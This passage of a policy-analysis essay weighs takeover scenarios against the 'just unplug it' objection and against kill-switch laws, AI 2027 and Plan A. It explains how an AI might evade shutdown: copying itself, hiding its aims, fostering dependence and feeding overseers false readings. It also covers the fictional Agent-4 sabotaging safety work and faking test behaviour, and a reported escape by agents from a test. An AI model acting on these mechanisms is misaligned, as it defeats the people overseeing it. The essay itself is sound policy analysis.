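| Each copy costs ten times as much to run | about 32 million |
| Training takes a tenth of the compute | about 32 million |
| Both changes together | about 3.2 million |
| Karnofsky's inputs, but only 1 percent as much compute is available for running copies as for training | about 3.2 million |

These changes are not extreme. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times the compute that the report expects to be available in 2036, the date he assumed. Both choices raise the number of copies, but he did not pick them to inflate it. He notes that using the report's central estimates together would strengthen his point but put the event further in the future. By the same reasoning, an earlier date means less training compute and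 fewer copies, which matters if superintelligence could come as soon as Christiano now thinks.

The formula implicitly assumes that the developer has as much computing power left for running copies as it used for training, and the last row of the table changes that assumption. One commenter asked about a company that had spent 99 percent of its budget on training. Someone replied under the essay that a company able to raise money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. Another implicit assumption, about working hours, makes the count too low. Copies don't sleep, so each would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

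A population of 3.2 million AI copies would still outnumber the US armed forces, but it would equal only about 0.06 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky's conclusion requires an AI population roughly as large as humanity's. He expects the copies to reach that size by earning money, renting more hardware and using it more efficiently. The smaller the starting number, the more his argument depends on that growth, which requires chips, buildings and electricity that people would have to supply.

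Lee disputed this step. In a reply to readers of Understanding AI, he said he knew Karnofsky's essay but had left it out of his article for lack of space. He then assumed the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. He argued that large factories would need permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realize what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need ports and airports before it could have factories, and someone would notice the deliveries. Lee thinks any such project would be "noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat."

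This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI has to build an army from nothing. Karnofsky's main scenario avoids the problem because people do most of the building. They put AI into companies, robots and weapons because it is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Officials grant the permits because the factories are legitimate when they open. Karnofsky admits that the risk of being switched off would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks such a large population of them would find somewhere safe from shutdown.

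By this point, the two men disagree less than they seem to. Lee advises keeping power stations and weapons under human control and being cautious about robots and self-driving cars. Karnofsky's main scenario describes a world where people did not take this advice. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will follow it while AI is making them money.

Karnofsky concedes a lot about the AIs' intelligence, but he still assumes that they all want the same thing and act together, which makes their task much easier. One commenter asked why AIs should be expected to cooperate, since even a small difference in goals might break up their alliance, and whether people could take advantage of that. The reply was that this was outside the scope of the essay, but that AIs developed in very similar ways might well share many goals. Lee's point about the second-best AI depends on this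 question, because if some capable AIs stay on the human side, the copies that Karnofsky counts are split between the two sides. His estimate of how many AIs there could be therefore doesn't establish how many would be enemies.

### Two other answers

Another reply comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, written after a visit to the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Officials there asked the writer whether they could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The usual technical answer is that an AI with a task may have reason to resist shutdown, because it will often do the task better if nobody can shut it down. The writer thought of that answer first, but was pleased that the conversation stayed on the practical question of what makes any system hard to switch off. The post recommends choosing between the two answers based on the audience and what one wants to achieve,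 which is unusually direct advice to select arguments for their persuasive effect.

It lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

- Speed: it gains power before people can react.
- Concealment: people don't notice its power, or don't notice that its aims are harmful.
- Robustness: it runs in many places, so no single plug stops it.
- Dependence: people need what it provides.
- Defense: it can hit back, or has laws or public opinion on its side.
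- Expansion: it copies itself or keeps growing.

Officials could follow the argument about dependence without believing in a scheming machine. Software engineers already design services to keep running when somebody cuts the power to some of the machines, and governments already know about banks that are too big to fail. Dependence also raises the question of who would do the unplugging, since anyone who profits from a system has a reason to keep it on. The author expected dependence to cause trouble soonest, partly through people who come to see AI systems as friends or partners.

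The familiar comparisons also limit how much the list can prove. Wildfires and invasive species are hard to stop for some of the same reasons, and neither has taken over the world. The list shows that switching something off can be difficult, but a further argument is needed to show that AI systems will have enough of these properties and will use them to gain control.

"Stuxnet, not Skynet," a 2023 LessWrong post, takes nearly the opposite approach to Karnofsky's. It assumes an AI far more capable than people but no exotic technology. The title refers to the worm that damaged Iran's enrichment machines while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. In the post's main scenario, an AI becomes a trusted adviser inside the company that built it and secretly extends its influence to the company's rivals. With its help, people automate the economy and their armed forces. By the end, people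 could still cut the power, but they don't know they should, because they depend on AI to tell them what is going on and the AI controls what they see.

According to the post, automating the economy is the hard part of such a takeover, and people will gladly help with it. The post accepts Lee's claim that AI needs people and treats this dependence as a problem for the AI to solve before it acts.

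Lee and "Stuxnet, not Skynet" draw opposite lessons from the Stuxnet worm. The post concludes that software can fool the people watching a machine. Lee counts the worm among the three worst attacks of its kind in fifteen years and points out that it merely slowed Iran down. Both readings are fair. As Lee also notes, the worm was widely believed to be the work of the American or Israeli government, so it is better evidence of what a state can do than of what an AI could do by itself.

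A mechanism chosen to beat one objection can support a policy other than the one the writer wants. One reader of "Stuxnet, not Skynet" commented that the post "concedes the entire argument that we should regulate uses" of AI, not intelligence itself. If a takeover requires robot factories and automated armies, a law could restrict those and leave AI research alone. The post, however, concludes that alignment has to be solved before anyone builds superintelligence. Another reader thought that detailed stories of extermination might put off people who doubt the danger, and that pointing to the general fragility of modern supply chains would be enough.

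A third comment distinguishes forecasting from "exploratory engineering," which works out what would be possible under simple assumptions that hardly anyone expects to hold exactly. Most answers to "just unplug it" are exploratory engineering. People who raise the objection claim that no route to takeover exists, so describing one possible route fully answers them, even if the writer expects events to go another way. Karnofsky describes his numbers as a simplified example and his account of how AIs could avoid shutdown as speculative.

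### What the objection selects for

Whatever assumptions they give up, writers who answer this objection need a mechanism in which cutting the power fails. Four features do most of this work:

- Copying means that there is no single machine to unplug.
- Concealment means that nobody tries in time.
- Dependence makes trying too expensive.
- Human helpers give the AI hands, and people to keep its servers running.

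The helpers could be people who don't know they are helping an AI, rather than the loyal conspirators Lee finds hard to imagine. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that warehouse staff and drivers already take directions from computers all day and would have no reason to be suspicious of an unusual instruction.

The objection also pushes some mechanisms out of public discussion. It assumes that one group of people can switch the AI off, recognizes the danger and wants to act, and three of the four families described earlier don't fit that assumption well. In gradual disempowerment, people can switch the systems off, but nobody wants to, because each system is useful and no single one is to blame. In a race between companies, a firm that switches off its own AI loses customers to a competitor. If a chief executive uses AI to seize power, the threat comes from the person who can switch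 it off.

Answers about people's dependence on AI could have kept attention on the slow story, and the post about the Foreign Office visit comes closest to doing this. One commenter there expected people to rely on narrow AI tools until unplugging them became unthinkable, even if everyone agreed that the tools carried a 1 percent chance of leading to extinction. A more general AI would emerge only later and inherit that reliance. But most answers to the objection treat dependence as just one obstacle in a fight with a hostile machine. An audience that accepts such an answer has learned that the machine may hide and spread, and will naturally ask for a more reliable way to shut it down.

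### Asking for a switch that might fail

Campaigners have asked for a kill switch. ControlAI, a group that briefs politicians on the risks of superintelligence, worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The popular name helps, since focus groups like the idea of a kill switch. The clause's formal title is *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), and it would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Eleven Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs signed it, and it was among the clauses before the Commons on June 16, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In the United States, members of both parties introduced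 an AI Kill Switch Act that summer, according to Fortune (2026).

These proposals are in tension with the answers to "just unplug it." Sobel's clause would require regular reports on AI that could "escape human oversight," but according to the LessWrong posts and Karnofsky, people should expect to have trouble switching off an AI that has escaped oversight. The post about the Foreign Office visit says that faster ways to shut down data centers "may be a minor palliative." People who warn about takeover therefore seem to be telling politicians both that they can't rely on switching AI off and that they should pass a law enabling them to do it.

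The British government made a similar argument in September 2026 when it rejected a call for an AI kill switch. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). Its reason, which did not involve an AI escaping, was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model stayed available or companies developed it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 scenario, had some sympathy with the refusal. In Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, he says that one country's switch would be mostly ineffective unless AI providers and the wider infrastructure took part.

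Supporters can reply that unplugging becomes unreliable once an AI has copied itself widely or made itself indispensable, so a switch must exist before anyone needs it, and somebody must be willing to use it soon. The two messages are then consistent. Sobel argues along these lines when he urges the government to act on superintelligence "while we still have time." Lee's article also supports the reply, because as long as AI needs human technicians, those technicians can obey an order to stop.

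The text of the clause rightly requires the switch to be built early. Data centers would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and regularly practice shutting down. Without this preparation, officials would have to work out whom to contact during an emergency. The minister could act first and explain to Parliament within seven days.

It does less to ensure that the switch is used early. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had already contributed to a security or operational failure, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would not need proof or have to wait for the catastrophe itself, but an AI that hides its intentions gives nobody such grounds. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*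 (2026). A similar escape in a British data center would trigger the power only if the minister could also link it to a catastrophic risk. Delay would make a spreading AI harder to shut down. If copies doubled every week, a thousand would become about a million in ten weeks, and every two weeks of delay would leave four times as many to find.

The clause is also aimed mostly at the systems that would be hardest to give up. It covers AI made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Switching off a system that hospitals or electricity companies use would cause some of the disruption that the power is meant to prevent, so a minister with uncertain evidence would have strong reason to delay. Read literally, the definition also seems to leave out a model that a company runs only for its own research, which is where Christiano now expects the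 danger to begin.

British law cannot close the gap overseas by itself. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. This principle does not yet specify who would switch off which systems.

Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that ministers had meanwhile proposed a clause of their own in October. It would give them a different kind of power, letting them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection does not stop an AI system by itself, but a minister who is supposed to pull the plug early needs early evidence, and inspectors are more likely to find it than someone waiting for a data center to fail.

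## Writing scenarios to support or test a policy

Anyone who drafts a kill switch for AI has to imagine what the AI will be doing when a government uses it, and one way to do this is to write a full scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has published two long ones. AI 2027, published in April 2025, was a forecast, and AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, was a recommendation. Four of Plan A's six named authors had also worked on AI 2027, so comparing the two shows how a takeover story changes when much the same people write it to recommend a policy instead of to predict events.

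### A forecast with two endings

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and each model helps build the next. China steals one of the models, and by September 2027 its leading company, DeepCent, is about two months behind. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed.

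Agent-4 becomes misaligned through ordinary training, which mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, there was no way to distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest during training. Agent-4 plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain, and doesn't try to escape. Researchers find signs of misalignment when its work on some safety tasks improves after they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage those tasks. The evidence is circumstantial, but a whistleblower leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*.

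In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story splits at this vote, which is 6–4 in both branches.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by being very useful and gains access to the armed forces by warning of Chinese weapons. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a peace under which a joint successor replaces them both, but both AIs are misaligned and the deal is really between them. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This mechanism combines several families, since one system bids for power, a race stops people from slowing down, and growing dependence makes it hard to turn back.

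In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-5 gets its way through ordinary lobbying and office politics. The project isn't sure that even a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and it notes that such claims "naturally engender skepticism." It thinks the story would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. Karnofsky made the same kind of concession about intelligence. Choosing lobbying over superhuman persuasion is a small case of selecting a mechanism partly because readers will find it easier to believe, although the project is also more confident that it would work.

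In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can no longer coordinate their lies. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictions and shut Agent-4 down. They then train a weaker model that reasons in plain English that people can read. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president shuts down the projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

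The vote delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. Humans keep control, but only a few of them. The AI Futures Project thinks the committee could plausibly either give up its power eventually or use its AI to end democracy.

### Is it advocacy?

Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (Sun, 2025) that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, which makes it dangerous to learn from. He and his coauthors instead tried to guess what would happen. They wrote one period at a time, ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played the companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, but Kokotajlo said the events were the team's best guess and that the story "wasn't written with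 any particular lesson in mind."

At least one reader has called AI 2027 an advocacy document, partly as praise. The website offers a good ending behind a green button and a bad ending behind a red one. Someone who reads both will probably conclude that the White House should centralize computing power and bring in outside oversight. The story is detailed enough for a vice president to picture doing this. The charge of advocacy doesn't depend on what the authors intended. Sun also reports Ben Recht's broader argument that people always frame scenarios to advance their own goals.

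AI 2027 states at the top of the page that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation." At the fork, the authors add that they would not endorse many of the choices in either branch and that their own proposals would look quite different, but they also say that slowing down is better than racing. So the charge is about half right. The authors recommend the vote to slow down, the one choice they put to the reader, but not the concentration of power that follows it.

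AI 2027 says its race ending was written without aiming for any particular result. The slowdown ending started from the same bad situation and looked for a way to reach a good outcome, which was harder and took several attempts. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast, while the slowdown ending is a search for a way out, but readers can't tell this from the two side-by-side buttons that present them.

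In an appendix, the authors attribute the slowdown's success partly to "luck" and to "virtuous people winning power struggles." MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one writer's view and not the institute's, goes further and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in it. The essay argues that Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 and copied itself out of the data center before any committee could vote. It also argues that political leaders would ask for better supervision, because that is how they manage people, and wouldn't see the need for a different kind of mind. In its view, a country that went back to a weaker model would fall behind, and if both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models somewhere else.

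The essay concludes that only a global moratorium seems likely to work. It recommends a different policy because it assumes a different takeover mechanism. If Agent-4 has already escaped by October 2027, a committee vote would come too late, and governments would have to act before anyone builds such a system.

AI 2027 could also help the AI companies it is meant to worry. Kokotajlo told Sun that they would probably cite it to raise money and to excuse cutting corners, since it features a Chinese rival two months behind. He said this kept him up at night a bit, but he argued that the companies would find another excuse without this one and that the public needs to know where AI is heading.

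### The year in the title

AI 2027 is named after the year in which its AIs overtake human researchers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthors explain in their notes that the scenario shows roughly their mode, the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can). Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035. Many readers still took 2027 as the date they expected.

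The mode of a forecast can fall years before its median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the other 48 percent spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but there is only a 25 percent chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50 percent.

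The MIRI essay explains why writing a scenario step by step tends to produce an early date. A writer who always picks the most plausible next step leaves out the wars, scandals and tariffs that each seem unlikely but together cause delays. Surprises can also speed things up, but not by as much as they can slow things down. The essay predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 as too fast, and said that a more prominent warning to readers would have been better.

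The prediction was right. A reader commenting on a later AI Futures Project post told Kokotajlo that 2027 had become the group's "claim to fame," and that its members weren't acting like people who had a year or two left. Kokotajlo replied that they had always given a range of dates and that his own median had been 2028. In November 2025 the authors moved their explanation from a footnote to the foreword.

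Setting the story in the most likely single year was honest, and the authors' method explains the choice well enough. A near date also makes it harder to put off dealing with a danger, but nothing they have published suggests that they chose it for this reason. The weak point was putting the year in the title and the later medians in a footnote, which gave people who knew only the title an exaggerated idea of the authors' confidence.

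### Testing a policy with a story

While they were working on their recommendations, the authors described how they wanted to check them. In AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, they ask anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If nobody can write one, they regard that as a serious warning sign. One of their examples is a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause, and the test goes roughly like this:

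1. Start from a concrete situation. It is 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster without knowing whether it is aligned, and DeepCent is two months behind.
2. Ask what each side will do next if it follows its incentives. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives DeepCent the lead.
3. Add the policy and see whether anything changes. Liability may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't get OpenBrain out of this dilemma.
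4. Change the assumptions and try again. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts will still be there afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful.

Liability therefore passes the test for one mechanism but fails it for another. The authors accept this, and also that a modest policy can be worth having even if it doesn't change how the story ends. For such policies, they suggest writing a story in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to contrive events to make it work.

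They also caught a mistake of their own this way. In a draft of their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realized that each country would need to verify the other's compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities to match. This is better evidence for the method than the liability example, because they already favored the pause and discovered what it was missing by writing the story.

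One reader objected to the question about incentives, arguing that governments often act on a leader's pride or whims, as with Donald Trump's tariffs. The reply was that the question is only a sanity check. A plan may rely on a president behaving irrationally, as long as it explains why the president would be irrational in that particular way.

The biggest risk may be that writers become too attached to one story. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to get stuck on their initial estimate. Using several scenarios helps. For example, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a British government set of five futures, leaves out UK policy so that officials can test policies against it.

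Whoever runs the test also picks the story. Liability does badly in AI 2027 largely because DeepCent is only two months behind. If it were two years behind, OpenBrain could stop for a while without losing its lead, and the threat of a large damages claim might persuade it to. A critic could say the test measured the gap between the companies rather than the merits of the law.

### Plan A

The second scenario is called Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction," according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander makes the same distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he calls the scenario a wish list. Readers can tell from this title, unlike the first scenario's, what kind of document they are reading. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

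The danger in Plan A is much the same as in AI 2027. *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the plan by hardlyworking1, describes the authors as mainly worried about AI takeover and as believing that rapid progress makes it far more likely. The turning point in AI 2027 is a committee vote at one company after a dangerous AI already exists, whereas in Plan A it is a deal between two governments that still have years to spare.

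Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the deal as arms control. The two countries regulate the most advanced AI together, so neither has to worry about the other cutting corners, and they require AI research ideas to be public. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the "verified slowdown" would have several companies in several countries advancing slowly, partly to keep power from collecting in one place. This is nearly the opposite of the slowdown ending, which merges the leading American projects into one. The delay is also ten years instead of four months, so readers would not have guessed this policy from the green button.

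Several readers questioned the plan's politics. One, commenting on the announcement, thought the plan assumed that by 2028 American leaders would see AI mainly as a race with China, when most politicians treat the two as separate issues. The same reader asked why a government under that much public pressure wouldn't simply use its legal powers to take over the AI companies. This applies scenario scrutiny to its inventors' own plan, and it is a good question because the president does something close to that in their slowdown ending. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader suspected that much of the plan was too strange to persuade politicians.

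Other skeptics doubt that anyone could enforce a deal. They argue that the United States could slow down but couldn't be sure that China had, and that countries would refuse inspections that might leak trade secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* presents this case to answer it. Plan A had run into the same problem, which is why the crash program was added to its draft. If superintelligence were going to arrive before 2030, the date in the plan, governments would have even less time to develop ways of checking on each other.

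### Which stories support which policies

Both scenarios are mainly about a race that ends with one or two AIs in charge. Other mechanisms strengthen the case for other policies. The table compares the four families of mechanism with four policies that campaigners and researchers often propose.

| Mechanism | Compute governance | Pause | Testing and incident reporting | Safeguards against human power grabs |
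|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast bid for power by one AI | Strong case if the AI needs a huge data center, weak if it can run on modest hardware | Strong case if the pause starts before the AI exists | Mixed: weaker models may give warnings, but a capable one can fake good behavior | Weak case: rules about who gives orders don't bind an AI that ignores them |
| Slow loss of control | Weak case: ordinary systems do the damage | Mixed: buys time, but existing systems keep spreading | Mixed: can track dependence, but there may be no single incident to report | Mixed: helps keep institutions answerable to people |
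| Competition among AIs and firms | Strong case if it covers every serious competitor | Strong case if everyone has to stop together | Weak case alone: each system can pass its own test | Mixed: spreading power out can add competitors |
| Power grab by a small group | Mixed: can show who has the chips, or put them in fewer hands | Mixed: withholds stronger tools, but gives power to whoever enforces it | Mixed: may reveal secret loyalties, but an obedient AI can pass | Strong case |

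Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers needed to train and run it. AI 2027 supports it because its authors think AI research depends heavily on computing power. In their appendix on treaties, a secret data center with 5 percent of the original computing power can do research only about 5 percent as fast, so a country that cheats a little gains little in the short run.

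A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040* raised the strongest counterargument, that researchers would probably discover and publish a far more efficient way to train AI, after which a superhuman system could run on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centers would then be of little use. Another reader estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, and one of the plan's defenders pointed out that Plan A also includes strong efforts to slow algorithmic progress.

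Chip controls work for much longer if something also slows the improvement of algorithms. If a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to train in 2030 and better algorithms halve that number every year, training it in 2040 will take only about 100 chips, which would be easy to hide. If the number halves only every five years, the project will still need 25,000 chips in 2040, and inspectors will have a reasonable chance of finding them.

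The two sides in that discussion also drew opposite conclusions about secrecy. The commenter who feared an efficient algorithm wanted to make it a crime to spread advanced AI research. Plan A would keep research ideas public so that outsiders can judge the risks. Another participant pointed out a problem with secrecy: if only Washington and Beijing knew the efficient method, each could run a superintelligence without the other finding out.

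The case for a pause is strongest if a single superintelligence anywhere could overpower everyone. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues on this basis that the treaty has to cover the whole world. PauseAI, a campaign group, also cites the risk of human power grabs, since it considers superintelligence too powerful for any one company or country to control. Slow loss of control supports a pause less well, because a country could stop training new models and still hand over more and more decisions to the models it already has.

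AI 2027 supports both sides of the argument about testing. Agent-4 recognizes most of the tests and behaves well in them, which supports PauseAI's warning against relying fully on evaluations. But researchers do become alarmed after adding noise to the model and taking crude readings of its internal activity, and the vote takes place because someone leaks the memo. If a law had required OpenBrain to report such findings, nobody would have had to leak them. So the story makes a stronger case for incident reporting than for a rule that lets a company release any model that passes its tests.

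Safeguards against human power grabs can conflict with the other policies. In the slowdown ending, the president gathers computing power in one place to protect OpenBrain's lead while its researchers work on safer models, which leaves a committee of 10 to 20 people with the means to run the country indefinitely. The committee has some protections, such as letting every member read the others' conversations with the AI. Having the AI reason in readable English helps with both problems, because the AI then has trouble hiding its own plans or a secret loyalty to the chief executive.

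Governments can act before deciding which mechanism is most likely. IFP, writing about the automation of AI research, recommends near-term policies that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be unlikely. Incident reporting does fairly well by this standard because it costs little and is of some use against most of the mechanisms. A global pause does badly because a mistaken one would be very expensive, so its supporters have to argue that their mechanism is likely enough, or its consequences terrible enough, to justify the cost.

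### Does the mechanism lead to the policy?

People who want a pause in AI development tend to describe mechanisms that only a pause would stop. Readers can't tell from the finished document whether these people want the pause because they believe in the mechanism or emphasize the mechanism because they want the pause.

The AI Futures Project published its forecast, AI 2027, 15 months before its recommendation, which suggests that the takeover mechanism came before the policy. This is weak evidence, because people can hold opinions for years before publishing them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, had already founded the Center for AI Policy, and AI 2027 linked to an op-ed containing some of its authors' proposals. The policy clearly did shape the draft of the later scenario, because its authors wanted a pause and rewrote earlier events to make one possible. Such rewriting is fine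 in a plan, which is supposed to show what success would take, but it would be a serious fault in a forecast.

What people do when their beliefs change is more informative. AI 2027 put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, and the MIRI essay objected that the leading companies were much closer than that. By early 2026, AI Futures Project could see several companies competing for the lead, and it changed the mechanism to fit that evidence. In its scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals trail by only one month. A large change in the group's forecasts would similarly test whether its beliefs or its policy came first. If the group came to expect superintelligence much sooner and reworked Plan A to fit, its beliefs would probably be driving its recommendations. The policy probably came first if the group kept the plan and looked for a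 new scenario to support it.

The argument about Plan A also suggests that people's beliefs about the danger affect which policies they support. The commenter who wanted to ban AI research put the chance of extinction or lost control at 98 percent if the leading labs continue as they are. One of the plan's authors, replying to another call for a much longer halt, agreed that the stricter alternative, Plan S, might be better than Plan A. People who think alignment is harder want longer delays, as we would expect if they choose a policy based on the danger they see. But someone who wanted a long delay for other reasons would also have a motive to call alignment hard, so the policy preference may have come first.

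Better evidence would come from people who choose a mechanism before they know which policy it will support. Researchers could estimate how likely each mechanism is before seeing a list of policy proposals. Writers who disagree about policy could each continue a story from the same starting point. The AI Futures Project may already have useful data, because dozens of people have played its tabletop exercises without knowing how they would end. The MIRI essay asks Kokotajlo to compile the results. These would show how often the games ended in a takeover and by which mechanism, though they could still reflect the organizers' choice of rules and starting positions.

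The group's contest for alternative scenarios shows how hard it is for judges to set aside their own views. It drew about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo told Sun that most were very poor. He marked down one in which life is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out and takes over, and another in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance. He may well have been right about both, but a judge who expected a sudden takeover would have scored the first one higher.

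## Sounding neither alarmist nor complacent

Skeptics can ridicule a detailed takeover scenario, so advocates who want politicians and officials to find them reasonable often describe the danger in more general terms. Some don't explain at all how a takeover would happen.

### A warning in 22 words

The best-known warning about AI includes no explanation of how AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

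Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about specific risks and remedies, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). He said that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The statement's introduction gives another reason. Experts found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, and a public list of names would let each of them see how many others were worried.

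Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. The shorter statement drew many more signatures from those companies, as Hendrycks's reasoning would predict. But the letter also asked the companies to pause training, and that may have put off their executives more than any of its claims about how AI could go wrong.

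People can have very different reasons for signing a statement that names no mechanism. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune (2023) that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years before and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. That explains why he wants to act early, but not what he thinks an AI would do. The signatures therefore show that many well-informed people take extinction seriously, but they don't support a particular route to it. Roose wrote at the time that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen."

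### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, the group behind the British kill switch amendment, used the 2023 statement to open its meetings with politicians. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work in the UK, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) contrasts two ways to begin.

When García Martínez meets a lawmaker, she prefers to quote the 2023 statement, hand over the list of signatories and explain who some of them are. She watches the lawmaker take in the names, says she too was surprised to see AI companies' own chief executives there, and only then explains what worries them. If an advocate starts by saying AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker will probably ask "How so?", and the advocate, a stranger with no special authority, then has to prove it. García Martínez thinks bringing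 up an escaped AI or a misaligned superintelligence at this point can seem abrupt.

She postpones the frightening scenarios because most lawmakers lack the background to follow them. By her estimate, 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. She cites Yudkowsky's advice that people who fail to explain something should usually have started several steps further back. So she explains that developers grow AI systems instead of building them line by line, and that companies now want both tools and agents that act on their own. She also describes experiments in which models misbehaved.

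Lawmakers also have to explain their support to constituents in their own words, so she looks for points they can remember and repeat. They can easily do that with "AI is grown, not built", but couldn't with a ten-step story like Sable's. Her talking points cover the beginning of a threat model, in which people create systems they don't understand and give them more independence, but include much less about how such a system would then take control of a country.

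"How so?" is a fair question, and a list of names doesn't answer it. A lawmaker can infer from the names that the subject deserves attention, but not that the signatories endorse whatever ControlAI says next. Some of them disagree with its policies. ControlAI's opening credits the statement to "Nobel Prize winners," whereas the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis won their Nobel Prizes in 2024, so the description is true of them now, but it gives the 2023 statement some prestige that its signatories earned later.

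One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support the campaign publicly, even though staffers and MPs had warned her that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction." But nobody briefed a similar group of lawmakers by starting with escape or superintelligence, the opening she avoids, so we can't tell from this result whether hers works better. The lawmakers she met had also agreed to a meeting about AI risk, and at first she sought out people already interested in AI, so they were probably more receptive than Parliament as a whole.

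Supporters also need to believe very little about mechanisms to sign the campaign text. The text reports what the experts said in 2023, adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez reasonably counts a signature as acknowledging the concern about extinction, but a lawmaker who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign in good conscience.

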